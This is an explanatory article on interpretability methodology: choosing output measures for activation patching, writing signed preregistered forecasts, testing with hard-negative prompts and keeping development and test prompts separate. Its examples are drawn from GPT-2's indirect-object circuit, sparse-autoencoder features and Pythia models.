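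*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned the remaining ambiguity into two hypotheses. The heads might suppress words the model considers false, or they might suppress copying of any kind. Both hypotheses imply the same sign on the original prompts, but they differ when the prompt states the truth, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that target falsehoods should not change Apple's score, whereas heads that suppress copying should lower it. The paper found that strengthening the heads could inhibit correct facts too, which supports general copy suppression. It also found that as the multiplier grew, the share of true answers first rose and then fell because GPT-2 increasingly gave neither answer, which the Apple–Google difference alone would not have revealed.

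### The case for other measures

Some researchers prefer to measure probability, which describes what the model is likely to output and is less likely to show a false recovery when a patch breaks the model. Suppose a corrupted prompt makes the model favour Alice over Bob, with a logit difference of −3.5, and a patch does so much damage that every token ends up with the same logit. The logit difference rises by 3.5 to 0, which looks like a partial recovery, but Bob's probability would be about 1 in 50,000, which shows that nothing recovered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* lists this as a flaw of the logit difference that probability does not share.

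The main argument against probability is the distortion mentioned earlier. According to the same guide, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The increase is less than one percentage point, but it requires the token's logit to rise by 9.22.

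Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide harmful components. In one experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the right name's average probability on the corrupted prompts was 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7-point cut-off for detecting a harmful head. The logit difference did detect this head. With a stronger corruption, the starting probability was 0.05%, and the probability measure missed both Negative Name Movers.

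The KL divergence compares the model's whole output before and after the intervention. With $P$ for the original probabilities and $Q$ for the new ones, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls KL divergence the "least flawed" of the measures it tried. KL divergence doesn't require choosing tokens, and it counts every deviation from the original model. When an early version of the search algorithm was used to maximise the logit difference instead, its candidate circuits had logit differences from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the known circuit. A search can make the logit difference too high by dropping the heads that work against the right answer, which KL divergence would penalise.

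The KL divergence is less suited to a signed forecast, though, because it is never negative and so can't show which way the model moved. It also responds to changes unrelated to the two names. Rounding causes problems too. Wu and colleagues got infinite values when the computer rounded tiny probabilities down to zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that rounding errors distort circuit scores below about one millionth and can even make them negative. These errors change which minor edges pass a threshold, but they barely affect the ranking of the largest edges.

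People often care most about accuracy in the end, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes it as a reasonable choice for confirming a finished hypothesis. But accuracy registers only changes that cross a threshold. A head that cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.2 leaves the answer unchanged, while one that takes it from 0.2 to −0.1 reverses the answer. When Tigges and colleagues patched one sentiment direction on real film reviews, the logit difference changed by 22.1% on average but the prediction reversed in only 14.8% of cases, so counting reversals alone would have missed any change in the other 85%.

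The logit difference is the best main measure for a signed forecast because it has a direction and the contributions of different components to it roughly add up. The log-probabilities of both tokens and the KL divergence can help detect an intervention that simply broke the model, and they take almost no extra compute once the model has run. Researchers still have to record which one measure they will use to judge the forecast.

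### Attribution is a poor guide to the sign

A researcher also needs some basis for predicting a sign. Direct logit attribution scores can mislead, although they are signed and take little compute, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows. In that study, researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as bread to Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported one in a sizeable minority of these trials, and in none of the trials without an injection.

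To find the cause, they broke the MLP layers' computation into features using transcoders, a close relative of sparse autoencoders. They then ranked the features by how much each raised the logit for "Yes" relative to the logit for "No". Ablating the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes", the obvious candidates, had no measurable effect on how often the model reported an injection. Copying those features' activity into runs without an injection produced almost no reports. But ablating fewer than 200 of the features that pushed hardest towards "No" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

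The direction of that last result depends on how the study defined ablation. Ablating a feature meant resetting it to its activity in a run without an injection. Many of the features that favour "No" are most active when there is no injection, and an injection suppresses them, so ablating them switched them back on and led to fewer "Yes" answers. Anyone who had assumed that ablation meant setting the features to zero would probably have predicted more "Yes" answers.

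The outcome was the detection rate, which another language model judged from whole responses. The "Yes" features may have shifted the Yes–No logit difference without changing the answers. Even so, a high attribution score did not identify the features that controlled the behaviour.

### A complete forecast

The forecast below is for the Alice-and-Bob task. All of its numerical predictions and thresholds are invented.

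| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Head 9.9 copies the name that has not been repeated |
| Component | Attention head 9.9 in GPT-2 small |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, only on the direct path to the logits |
| Position | The final token of the prompt |
| Contrast tokens | $A$ is the right name and $B$ is the repeated name, both single tokens that begin with a space; each name is $A$ as often as it is $B$ |
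| Measure | Logit difference with the intervention minus logit difference without it |
| Sign | Negative |
| Range | Best guess −1.5; average between −2.5 and −0.5; 80% of single prompts in the same range |
| Near-zero band | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Baseline condition | The unmodified model on the same prompts; as a control, the same replacement in three randomly drawn layer-9 heads outside the circuit, with an average effect in the near-zero band |
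| Pass bar | On 20 prompts from 20 templates, at least 18 effects below −0.2; average in range; at least half of the average effect comes from a fall in $A$; control as predicted |
| Refuted if | The average effect is above −0.2, or more than half of it comes from a rise in $B$ |

Any other result is a failed forecast that leaves the hypothesis open. For example, an average of −3.5 would mean the researcher predicted the direction correctly but misjudged the size. Without this middle category, people would be tempted to count near misses as passes.

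The words "only on the direct path" change the prediction a great deal because they exclude compensation by the backup heads, which would occur in an ordinary ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a study in which backup components restored about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, an ordinary ablation would shrink a direct effect of −1.5 to about −0.45, just outside the predicted range, even if the hypothesis were right.

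The near-zero band is needed because hardly any intervention has an effect of exactly zero. One way to set it is to ablate heads outside the circuit on development prompts and measure how widely their effects vary. The control heads in the test then show whether the replacement itself disturbs the model. Campregher and colleagues ran a similar control, changing the attention of randomly chosen heads to check that their results depended on the particular heads they had picked.

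Wang and colleagues ran much the same experiment in 2022, so passing this test on their sentences would add little. The format is more useful for a head, model or type of sentence that nobody has tested.

### Scoring the forecast

Sign accuracy is the share of prompts on which the effect had the predicted sign. The effect is the change in the logit difference, so a fall from 3.5 to 2.0 counts as negative even though the correct name still has the higher logit. Absolute error is the distance between the best guess and the result, averaged over prompts. Interval coverage is the share of results that fall within the predicted range.

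Suppose the first five effects are −1.9, −1.2, −0.3, −2.8 and +0.4 (also invented). Four of the five signs are right, so sign accuracy is 80%. The errors against a best guess of −1.5 are 0.4, 0.3, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9, which average 1.02. Only two results fall between −2.5 and −0.5, so coverage is 40%, not the forecast 80%. The average effect, −1.16, is within the range, so checking only the average would miss how poor the forecast was on individual prompts. Coverage needs to be judged together with the width of the range, since a range of −100 to 100 would cover all five effects.

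Sign accuracy has a simple significance test. If each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right by luck is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{18} + \binom{20}{19} + \binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{190 + 20 + 1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0002$$

Prompts from one template break the independence assumption. Twenty sentences that differ only in their names and objects share the same grammar and name order, and GPT-2 small's circuit for this task depends on name order. In the extreme case, one property of the template fixes the sign on all 20 prompts, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right on all of them. If there are five templates of four prompts each, and the sign is the same within each template, the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Real prompts fall between these cases and full independence. The example forecast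 therefore uses 20 templates with one prompt each. A researcher with fewer templates can average the effects within each one and count templates instead of prompts.

The two signs may not be equally likely either. When the right name already has the higher logit, almost any damage to the model tends to shrink its lead, so "negative" is a safe guess. If ablating a random head lowered the logit difference on 70% of prompts, the chance of at least 18 negative results out of 20 would be about 3.5%, even with independent prompts, which is more than 170 times the figure from the coin-flip calculation. Researchers can use the control heads to estimate how often ablating a random head lowers the logit difference. The coin-flip calculation also doesn't apply to predictions of "near zero", because the chance of a result landing in that band by luck depends on how wide the researcher made it.

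## Controlled tests with hard-negative prompts

Suppose the hypothesis is that head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name, and ablating it lowers the logit difference by 1.5 on the Alice-and-Bob prompt, as forecast. The result would be the same if the head promoted names in general, and the second-mentioned name most strongly, or if the ablation did so much damage that every strong preference in the model shrank. Testing more prompts with the same structure won't distinguish these explanations, because all three imply a fall on each prompt.

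Hard-negative prompts, for which the hypothesis predicts no effect or a reversal, can separate the three explanations. By Bayes' rule, one such prompt can be more informative than another ordinary one. If copying and general damage would each produce a fall on a new prompt of the original kind 90% of the time, seeing a fall leaves the odds between them unchanged. But if copying would give a near-zero effect on a hard-negative prompt 80% of the time and damage only 10% of the time, a near-zero result multiplies the odds in favour of copying by 8.

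### Three negatives for the Alice-and-Bob prompt

The focal prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", and the measure is Bob's logit minus Alice's. The first hard negative is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a book to", which makes Alice the right answer. The measure stays the same, so without ablation it should be about −3.5 instead of 3.5. If head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name, ablating it lowers Alice's logit and raises the difference, so the forecast is a change of +1.5. If the head favours Bob, or whichever name comes second, ablating it would lower the difference on both prompts. The predicted sign reverses only if the contrast tokens are fixed. In the forecast format described earlier, $A$ is always the right name, so the predicted sign would stay negative.

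The second negative brings in a third person: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a book to". No name repeats, so under the hypothesis the head should not favor Bob over Alice, and the forecast effect is near zero. This prompt can reveal a preference that operates alongside the copying. Suppose the effects were −2.0 when Alice gives the book and +1.0 when Bob does (invented numbers). Both signs match the forecast, but the results also fit a copying effect of 1.5 in each direction plus a constant −0.5 from a preference for the second name. The Carol sentence would show the −0.5 by itself. Such a preference is a real possibility, because Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 sometimes relies on a signal for the second item in a pair.

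Head 9.9 may still be active on the Carol sentence. Wang and colleagues simulated each Name Mover's output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Ablating 9.9 could therefore make both Bob and Alice less likely, and the near-zero forecast applies only to the difference between them.

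The third negative, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice bought a bottle of", keeps the names and the repetition of the focal prompt, but the next word should be an object instead of a name. The contrast tokens therefore have to change, for instance to "wine" and "milk". If the model normally gives "wine" a higher probability than "milk", general damage should shrink that gap, while removing a head that copies names should leave it unchanged. The log-probabilities of the names can also show whether the head promotes names everywhere. If it does, ablating it would make "Bob" less likely even after "a bottle of".

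| Explanation | Alice gives | Bob gives | Carol gives | "a bottle of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head copies the unrepeated name | Falls | Rises | Near zero | Near zero |
| The head favours the second name | Falls | Falls | Falls | Near zero |
| The ablation damages everything | Falls | Rises | Near zero | Falls |

General damage to the model also passes the first two negatives. It moves a difference of −3.5 up towards zero, which looks like the forecast reversal, and it changes little on the Carol sentence because there is no difference to shrink. A researcher who stopped after these two negatives could therefore get three correct forecasts from an ablation that had simply broken the model.

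### Choosing the prompts

The four sentences above have 14 tokens each, so the model makes its prediction at the same position every time. They share most of their vocabulary, and the names are all single tokens. Changing a name can accidentally change the length. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found that GPT-2 splits names such as Beatrice and Bartholomew into two or three tokens, so replacing Bob with Beatrice would spread the name over several positions and move the prediction to a later one.

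Mean ablation also needs an average taken over matching sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output only over sentences with the same template, because a given position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. The bottle sentence therefore needs its own average, taken over bottle sentences with three unrelated names. Otherwise the replacement could bring in grammatical information from a different template.

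Ideally, a hard negative changes only one factor. The Bob and Carol sentences each differ from the focal prompt by one word, but the bottle sentence has a new verb, object and ending. An intermediate version fixes this: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice bought a bottle for". The next word is a name again, and the hypothesis predicts a fall in Bob's lead over Alice. If the effect appears with "for" and disappears with "of", the new verb can't be the reason it disappears.

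The researcher should also check the model's ordinary behaviour before intervening. The bottle sentence can detect damage only if "wine" starts well ahead of "milk". A rule such as "drop any sentence where the lead is below 2 logits" is harmless if the researcher sets it before the ablation, and selecting large leads makes damage easier to see. For the Carol sentence, the researcher should check that there is no such lead, because if the model already prefers Bob by 2 logits for some other reason, the ablation has a difference to remove.

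The preregistration has to specify the near-zero band and a rule for deciding whether an effect falls inside it. One option is to require the whole 95% confidence interval to fit within the band. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because a small, noisy experiment can produce one even when the true effect is not near zero. With a band of −0.2 to 0.2, an average effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 meets the requirement, since the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. If the standard error is 0.15, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.34 and the result is inconclusive.

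A near-zero effect on hard-negative prompts also means little if the ablation has no effect on any prompts. The same ablation, run with the same code, has to produce its predicted effect on the focal prompts.

Control components should match the target in type and layer, and preferably in how strongly their removal disturbs the model, because nearly any target would look important next to a control head that writes almost nothing. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that a strong enough intervention produces an easily described effect whatever it targets, so they compare interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the average KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the intervention.

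### Random text is a weak negative

Researchers usually score a label for a sparse-autoencoder feature by asking another language model to use it to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. If the second group is random text, a label can be far too broad and still score well. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its label is "the word bank". Few random passages contain "bank", so the label separates the two groups almost perfectly. Adding passages about savings banks to the second group would expose the mistake, because they contain the word but don't activate the feature.

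Paulo and colleagues explain that a randomly chosen passage is very unlikely to be a hard negative, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of text. EleutherAI, the research group that led this work, calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among passages that activate a neighbouring feature, one with a similar direction in the model's activations.

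The same label can score very differently on two tasks. One feature's label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". A judge using this label scored 0.90 when deciding whether the right words were highlighted in passages, but 0.43 when deciding which whole passages, shown without highlights, activated the feature. The label described the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the feature responded to it, and only the harder task showed this.

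Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, built a method around close negatives, which are negative sentences chosen by similarity. These made labels easier to falsify and exposed biases in existing methods. They also replaced the single short label with a structured explanation of several components, which they refined repeatedly. This suits features that respond to more than one thing, because a single phrase for such a feature tends to become so broad that it covers everything.

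### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Two of those researchers then examined the stronger claim that some features represent reasoning. Studies had found candidate features by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with text in which it doesn't, and keeping the features more active on the first kind. But step-by-step text also contains many more phrases like "Let's break this down", so a feature that detects such phrases would pass the same comparison.

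Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and took from each the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.

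The first test inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, such as three single words, into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, which favours finding an effect. Large effects, where the average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates in the 14 main combinations. Even so, a few words were enough to activate many features that had looked like detectors of reasoning.

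For the candidates that survived, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It guessed what the feature detected, then wrote two kinds of text:

| Text | What the feature should do if it detects reasoning | What counted as a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, but the suspected phrases or style | Stay inactive | Activation above 50% of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples |
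| The original reasoning in different words | Stay active | Activation below 5% of that maximum |

The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria. One example in the paper is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". It is written in the style of a reasoning trace but contains no reasoning.

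Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparse autoencoders might prefer such cues. Suppose reasoning text always activates one direction, for a word like "wait", along with a second component that varies with the wording and is spread over $n$ other directions. Training penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder keeps the single large contribution and drops many of the small ones. In their simplified model, the share of the varying component that survives is at most

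$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $b$ is the size of the varying component. At $u = 1$ the limit is 48%. With four times as many directions, $u$ doubles and the limit is 5%. If real autoencoders behave like this, the features that stand out in a comparison of reasoning and ordinary text will often be the superficial ones.

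The score of 0 out of 248 is hard to interpret because the criteria were strict and the search had ten chances to find counterexamples. The main experiments did not run a feature with a well-established meaning through the same search, so it isn't clear how often a good feature would pass. The result also covers only single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could combine a cue with some part of the reasoning.

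They also amplified the top three features in one model, and accuracy didn't rise on either of two hard question sets. The paper describes the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, which seems too mild because one feature cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Pushing any direction hard enough can damage a model, so this fall alone doesn't support the claim that the feature controls reasoning, though someone who already believed that could have presented it as confirmation. Supporting the claim would also require testing a matched control direction and a task without reasoning.

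### Features for single names

Munigety's study comes closest to the running example. It trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the final token of 2,000 indirect-object prompts, which used 16 names. For every name, at least one feature had an average activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name.

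Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the name it responds to was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. These negatives were fairly easy, because an inactive feature contributes nothing, so the effect on prompts without the name would be near zero under any explanation. A harder negative would keep the feature active where it shouldn't matter under the hypothesis. For the feature that responds to Mary, this could be a sentence that has Mary as the unrepeated name and ends in "a bottle of", provided the feature is still active there.

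Ablating 15 of the features together left the right name ahead on 98.4% of prompts, and the average logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but that the model has other ways to reach it. That is probably right, given what Wang and colleagues found about backup heads, but this test is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the 15 features belong to names that don't appear in a given prompt, so the ablation may have removed little more than one active feature per prompt.

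When the prompts were reworded to "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to", the ten features stayed active, with average activations of 27 to 44. But ablating them had less than half the effect, 0.42 logits compared with 0.89 on the original wording in the same comparison. For the Sid feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08, though figures for single features are noisy, and another batch of original sentences gave 0.34. Head 9.9's contribution, measured by patching, barely changed. A feature's activity on a new prompt therefore doesn't show that ablating it there will have the predicted effect.

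The features were also narrower than their labels. None of the ten was the most active feature for any of eight new names, such as Anna and Peter. A single feature outside the ten was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate.

Munigety lists hypotheses as pre-registered, but the one about ablation could not have failed because it allowed for the features being necessary, contributing, or having no effect. A single hard-negative prompt with a stated range for the predicted result would have been a stricter test.

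### Circuits that matter for every task

Whole circuits can fail tests with much easier negatives. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 separate prompts from every task.

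For a task $A$, write $D_A^B$ for the fall in accuracy on $A$ after ablating the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A = D_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} D_A^B$$

A gap near zero means any other task's circuit does about as much harm as the task's own. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate patching. They also measured how much of a single prompt's circuit the task circuit covered.

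| Units in the circuit | Method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Median share of a prompt's circuit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Circuits made of heads and layers were stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks. On most tasks, they had still passed a common control, because ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. This control rules out the possibility that removing so many parts would break anything, but the researchers had to test other tasks to see whether these particular parts were needed for everything. Addition doesn't resemble indirect object identification, so a circuit that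 fails a comparison between those two tasks would be unlikely to pass one with a near-identical prompt.

The overlap between circuits explains much of the result. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23. At this level, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

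Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one task used. Only addition showed clear specificity. Ablating the components unique to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

Neurons gave much more specific results, although few neurons recurred across a task's prompts. Indirect object identification was again an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged, so the average gap of nearly 30 points is weak evidence about the running example. Accuracy may also hide some specificity at the coarser level, because the gap is zero when two ablations both reduce accuracy to zero, even if one reduced the logit difference far more.

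### Brackets in a comment

A good explanation of a mechanism can also imply where the model will go wrong. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which makes circuits much easier to trace. One task was to close a list, which takes one bracket for a flat list such as `[1, 2` and two for a nested list.

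In the circuit they found, one component detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the preceding text, and a second head acts as a threshold: if the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets. On ordinary prompts this is hard to distinguish from properly tracking which brackets are still open. But an average depends on the length of the text and on brackets that have nothing to do with the list. With invented numbers:

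| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 13 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |

A threshold of 0.15 gives the right answer for only two of the four lists, the short ones. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt and found that unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, while long nested lists made it use only one. A model that tracked brackets properly would have made neither mistake.

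Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights were not mostly zero. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to their sparse models. It also means that someone could have predicted the weakness without the circuit, by guessing that small models do worse on long inputs. More specific evidence is that the failures tracked the strength of the internal signal for nesting depth, which weakened as the list grew. Stray brackets in a comment are a sharper test than length, but they would fool any crude method of counting brackets. The model's failure on this test therefore supports counting over proper tracking, but it doesn't show that the model counts by averaging.

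### When a negative fails

Networks reuse their parts, so an explanation of one behaviour can be correct even if the intervention also affects others. Li and Subramani raise this objection to their own framing, suggesting that reuse may be part of how models generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components: 14 whole MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Removing parts like these would harm almost any behaviour, including ones that a researcher had explained correctly.

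How much this matters depends on the claim. "Head 9.9 is the model's name-copying head, so we can remove it safely" implies that the head does nothing else, so an effect on the bottle sentence refutes it. "Head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name" allows the head to do other things, so the same effect doesn't refute it, but does weaken the evidence for it because general damage is again a possible explanation.

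If ablating head 9.9 cuts the lead of "wine" by 0.5 logits and ablating the control heads does the same, the replacement method is probably disturbing the model. If only ablating 9.9 has this effect, the head may have a second function. A narrower intervention, such as changing only the head's output in the direction of the names, could separate the two functions. Restricting the ablation to the final token, as in the example forecast, also prevents some unrelated effects.

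The record should state in advance what each failure would mean, because nearly any failure can be explained afterwards. In the running example, if the effect stays negative when Bob gives the book, the hypothesis is wrong. A small effect on the Carol sentence would only narrow the hypothesis. For the bottle sentence, the researcher could allow an effect up to a fifth as large as the one on the focal prompt, which accepts some reuse but still lets the test fail.

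Narrowing a hypothesis is legitimate as long as the researcher tests the new version on new prompts. Suppose the effect on the Carol sentence is −0.5, and the researcher proposes that head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name and also slightly favours the second name. This version predicts an effect of about +0.5 on Bob's logit minus Alice's in "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Carol gave a book to", because Alice comes second. If the effect is still −0.5, the head favours Bob in either position.

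## Separating development prompts from test prompts

The prompt "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Carol gave a book to" is new in that nobody has run the ablation on it, but it has the same names and wording as the sentences that suggested the revised hypothesis. If head 9.9 does something peculiar with the name Bob, or with "went to the store", that will affect both the old and new results. A stricter test needs prompts that differ from those the researcher has studied, and rules for keeping the two sets apart.

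### What each set is for

Researchers can run any intervention on the development prompts as often as they like and use the results for any choice. They run the intervention on the test prompts only once, after the predictions are locked. Before then, they may check that the names in the test prompts are single tokens and that the unmodified model gives the right answer, as long as the rule for dropping prompts is already in writing. Averages and summaries also count as results, so if someone adjusts a threshold after hearing that "it worked on most of the test prompts", the test set has become a development set.

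The focal case stays in the development set permanently because the researcher wrote the hypothesis to fit it, and a new forecast doesn't change that. The researcher can still use the case to check that the ablation code works, but it can't count towards the pass bar. Prompts whose results the researcher has read about also stay in the development set. For head 9.9, these include the sentences that Wang and colleagues published. The hard negatives about Alice, Bob and the store join the development set once someone has run them, so the test set needs its own versions with different names and wording.

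### Splitting by names and templates

Randomly splitting prompts built from templates can produce a test set that consists mostly of development prompts with one word changed. Suppose a researcher has 16 names, eight sentence templates and five objects. Every ordered pair of names makes one prompt per template and object, which gives 16 × 15 × 8 × 5 = 9,600 prompts. Each prompt has four variants that differ only in the object, such as "a ring" instead of "a book". If the researcher assigns half of the prompts to the test set at random, the chance that at least one of a test prompt's variants ends up in the development set is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

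This brings back some of the inflation that fresh prompts should remove. Suppose that none of 200 heads has any effect on average across sentences in general, but that each head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher measures every head on four templates with 25 prompts each. The averages then have a standard deviation of

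$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{4} + \frac{1^2}{100}} \approx 0.18$$

and the top head shows an effect of about 0.50 logits. On 100 new prompts from the same four templates, it will still show about 0.34 on average, because the part of its luck that came from the templates carries over. A researcher who treats the prompts as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.1 and consider the effect confirmed. On new templates, the expected effect is zero.

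Names can leak in the same way. If Munigety had tested the name features with a random split, all 16 original names would have appeared in both the development and test prompts, and the features would have looked more general than they were.

It is safer to divide the names and templates first and then generate the prompts. In the running example, Alice, Bob, Carol and the store sentence go into development with five other names and three other templates. A test prompt might be "After lunch, Emma and Jack sat in the garden, and Emma passed a cup to". Each template's hard negatives go into the same set as the template. Unless the hypothesis is that the effect carries over from one name order to the other, both sets should contain both orders, because GPT-2 small's circuit depends on the order.

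This split leaves 1,120 prompts in each set. The other 7,360 combine development names or templates with test ones, so they belong to neither set. They are still useful if the forecast fails, because putting development names into test templates can show whether the names or the wording caused the failure. Discarding generated prompts does little harm, but having four test templates instead of eight is a real loss, since prompts from the same template can all give the same result.

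### When two sets are not enough

A project often involves several choices between the first idea and the final run, and some of them need prompts of their own.

| Use | What the researcher does | Problem to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Notices the behaviour and proposes a mechanism | Treating these results as confirmation |
| Component selection | Ranks the heads and picks one | The winner's effect is too large on the prompts that selected it |
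| Calibration | Estimates the size of the effect and sets the near-zero band | A forecast based on the selection prompts will be too large |
| Replacement averages | Averages the head's output for mean ablation | The average may contain information about the test names |
| Final test | Runs the locked forecast once | Overlap with any of the other sets |

Only the final test always needs its own prompts. Discovery and component selection can share prompts if neither result will count as evidence. Calibration also needs its own prompts when the forecast includes an effect size. Suppose head 9.9 ranked first with a measured effect of −1.5, but its true effect is −1.1. A forecast centred on −1.5 could fail even though the hypothesis is right.

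Mean ablation needs an average over sentences with the same template, so when development and test prompts use different templates, the development prompts can't supply the averages for the test. This matters less if the experiment replaces only the output at the final token, which comes just before the answer in every template. Otherwise, the researcher can set aside some extra names, put them into the test templates, and use those prompts only for the averages.

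### Freezing the heads before the test

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the indirect-object task in Pythia models, whose developers released copies from many points in training. Early on, these models prefer the repeated name. At its worst point, the model with 160 million parameters favoured the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. Since a worst point is also the winner of a search, the researchers located it with one set of names and checked it with another, which gave the same training step. They then looked for heads that caused the error:

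1. On a selection set, they replaced the output of each head in turn. They kept a head if this raised both the right name's probability and its lead over the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and a name from outside the prompt.
2. On a separate validation set, they ranked the remaining heads. Then they froze the list.
3. They divided the remaining names and templates into two groups with nothing in common. The first group had 64 name pairs, in sentences where no name repeats, and they averaged each frozen head's output over these sentences.
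4. The second group had 192 name pairs, in sentences with a repeated name. Here they replaced the outputs of all the frozen heads at the final token with those averages, and measured the change in the logit difference.

| Model | Heads in the frozen list | Effect (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, official | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
| 160M, trained separately | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | 0.004 to 0.362 |
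| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | 0.165 to 0.640 |

The separate test set matters a great deal here because the first step checked only the signs of the effects. If the two measures tend to agree, a head whose measured effects were pure noise would pass at least a quarter of the time. The ranking appears to have removed no heads, since the frozen lists have as many as passed the first step. Some of the listed heads may therefore do nothing, but the lists as a whole raised the logit difference on names and templates that were not used to choose them.

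Dahiya and Blondin also compared each 160M list with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as attention to the names. In the official model, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.092 logits on this new set of prompts, and no control set exceeded 0.056. In the separately trained model, the chosen heads had an effect of 0.319 and the highest control set reached 0.316, so the evidence for those 12 heads in particular is much weaker.

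Having only three or four groups of templates per model limits the precision of the main results. Resampling only the name pairs gave an interval of 0.110 to 0.248 for the separately trained model. Resampling the templates as well widened it to the range in the table, which barely excludes zero.

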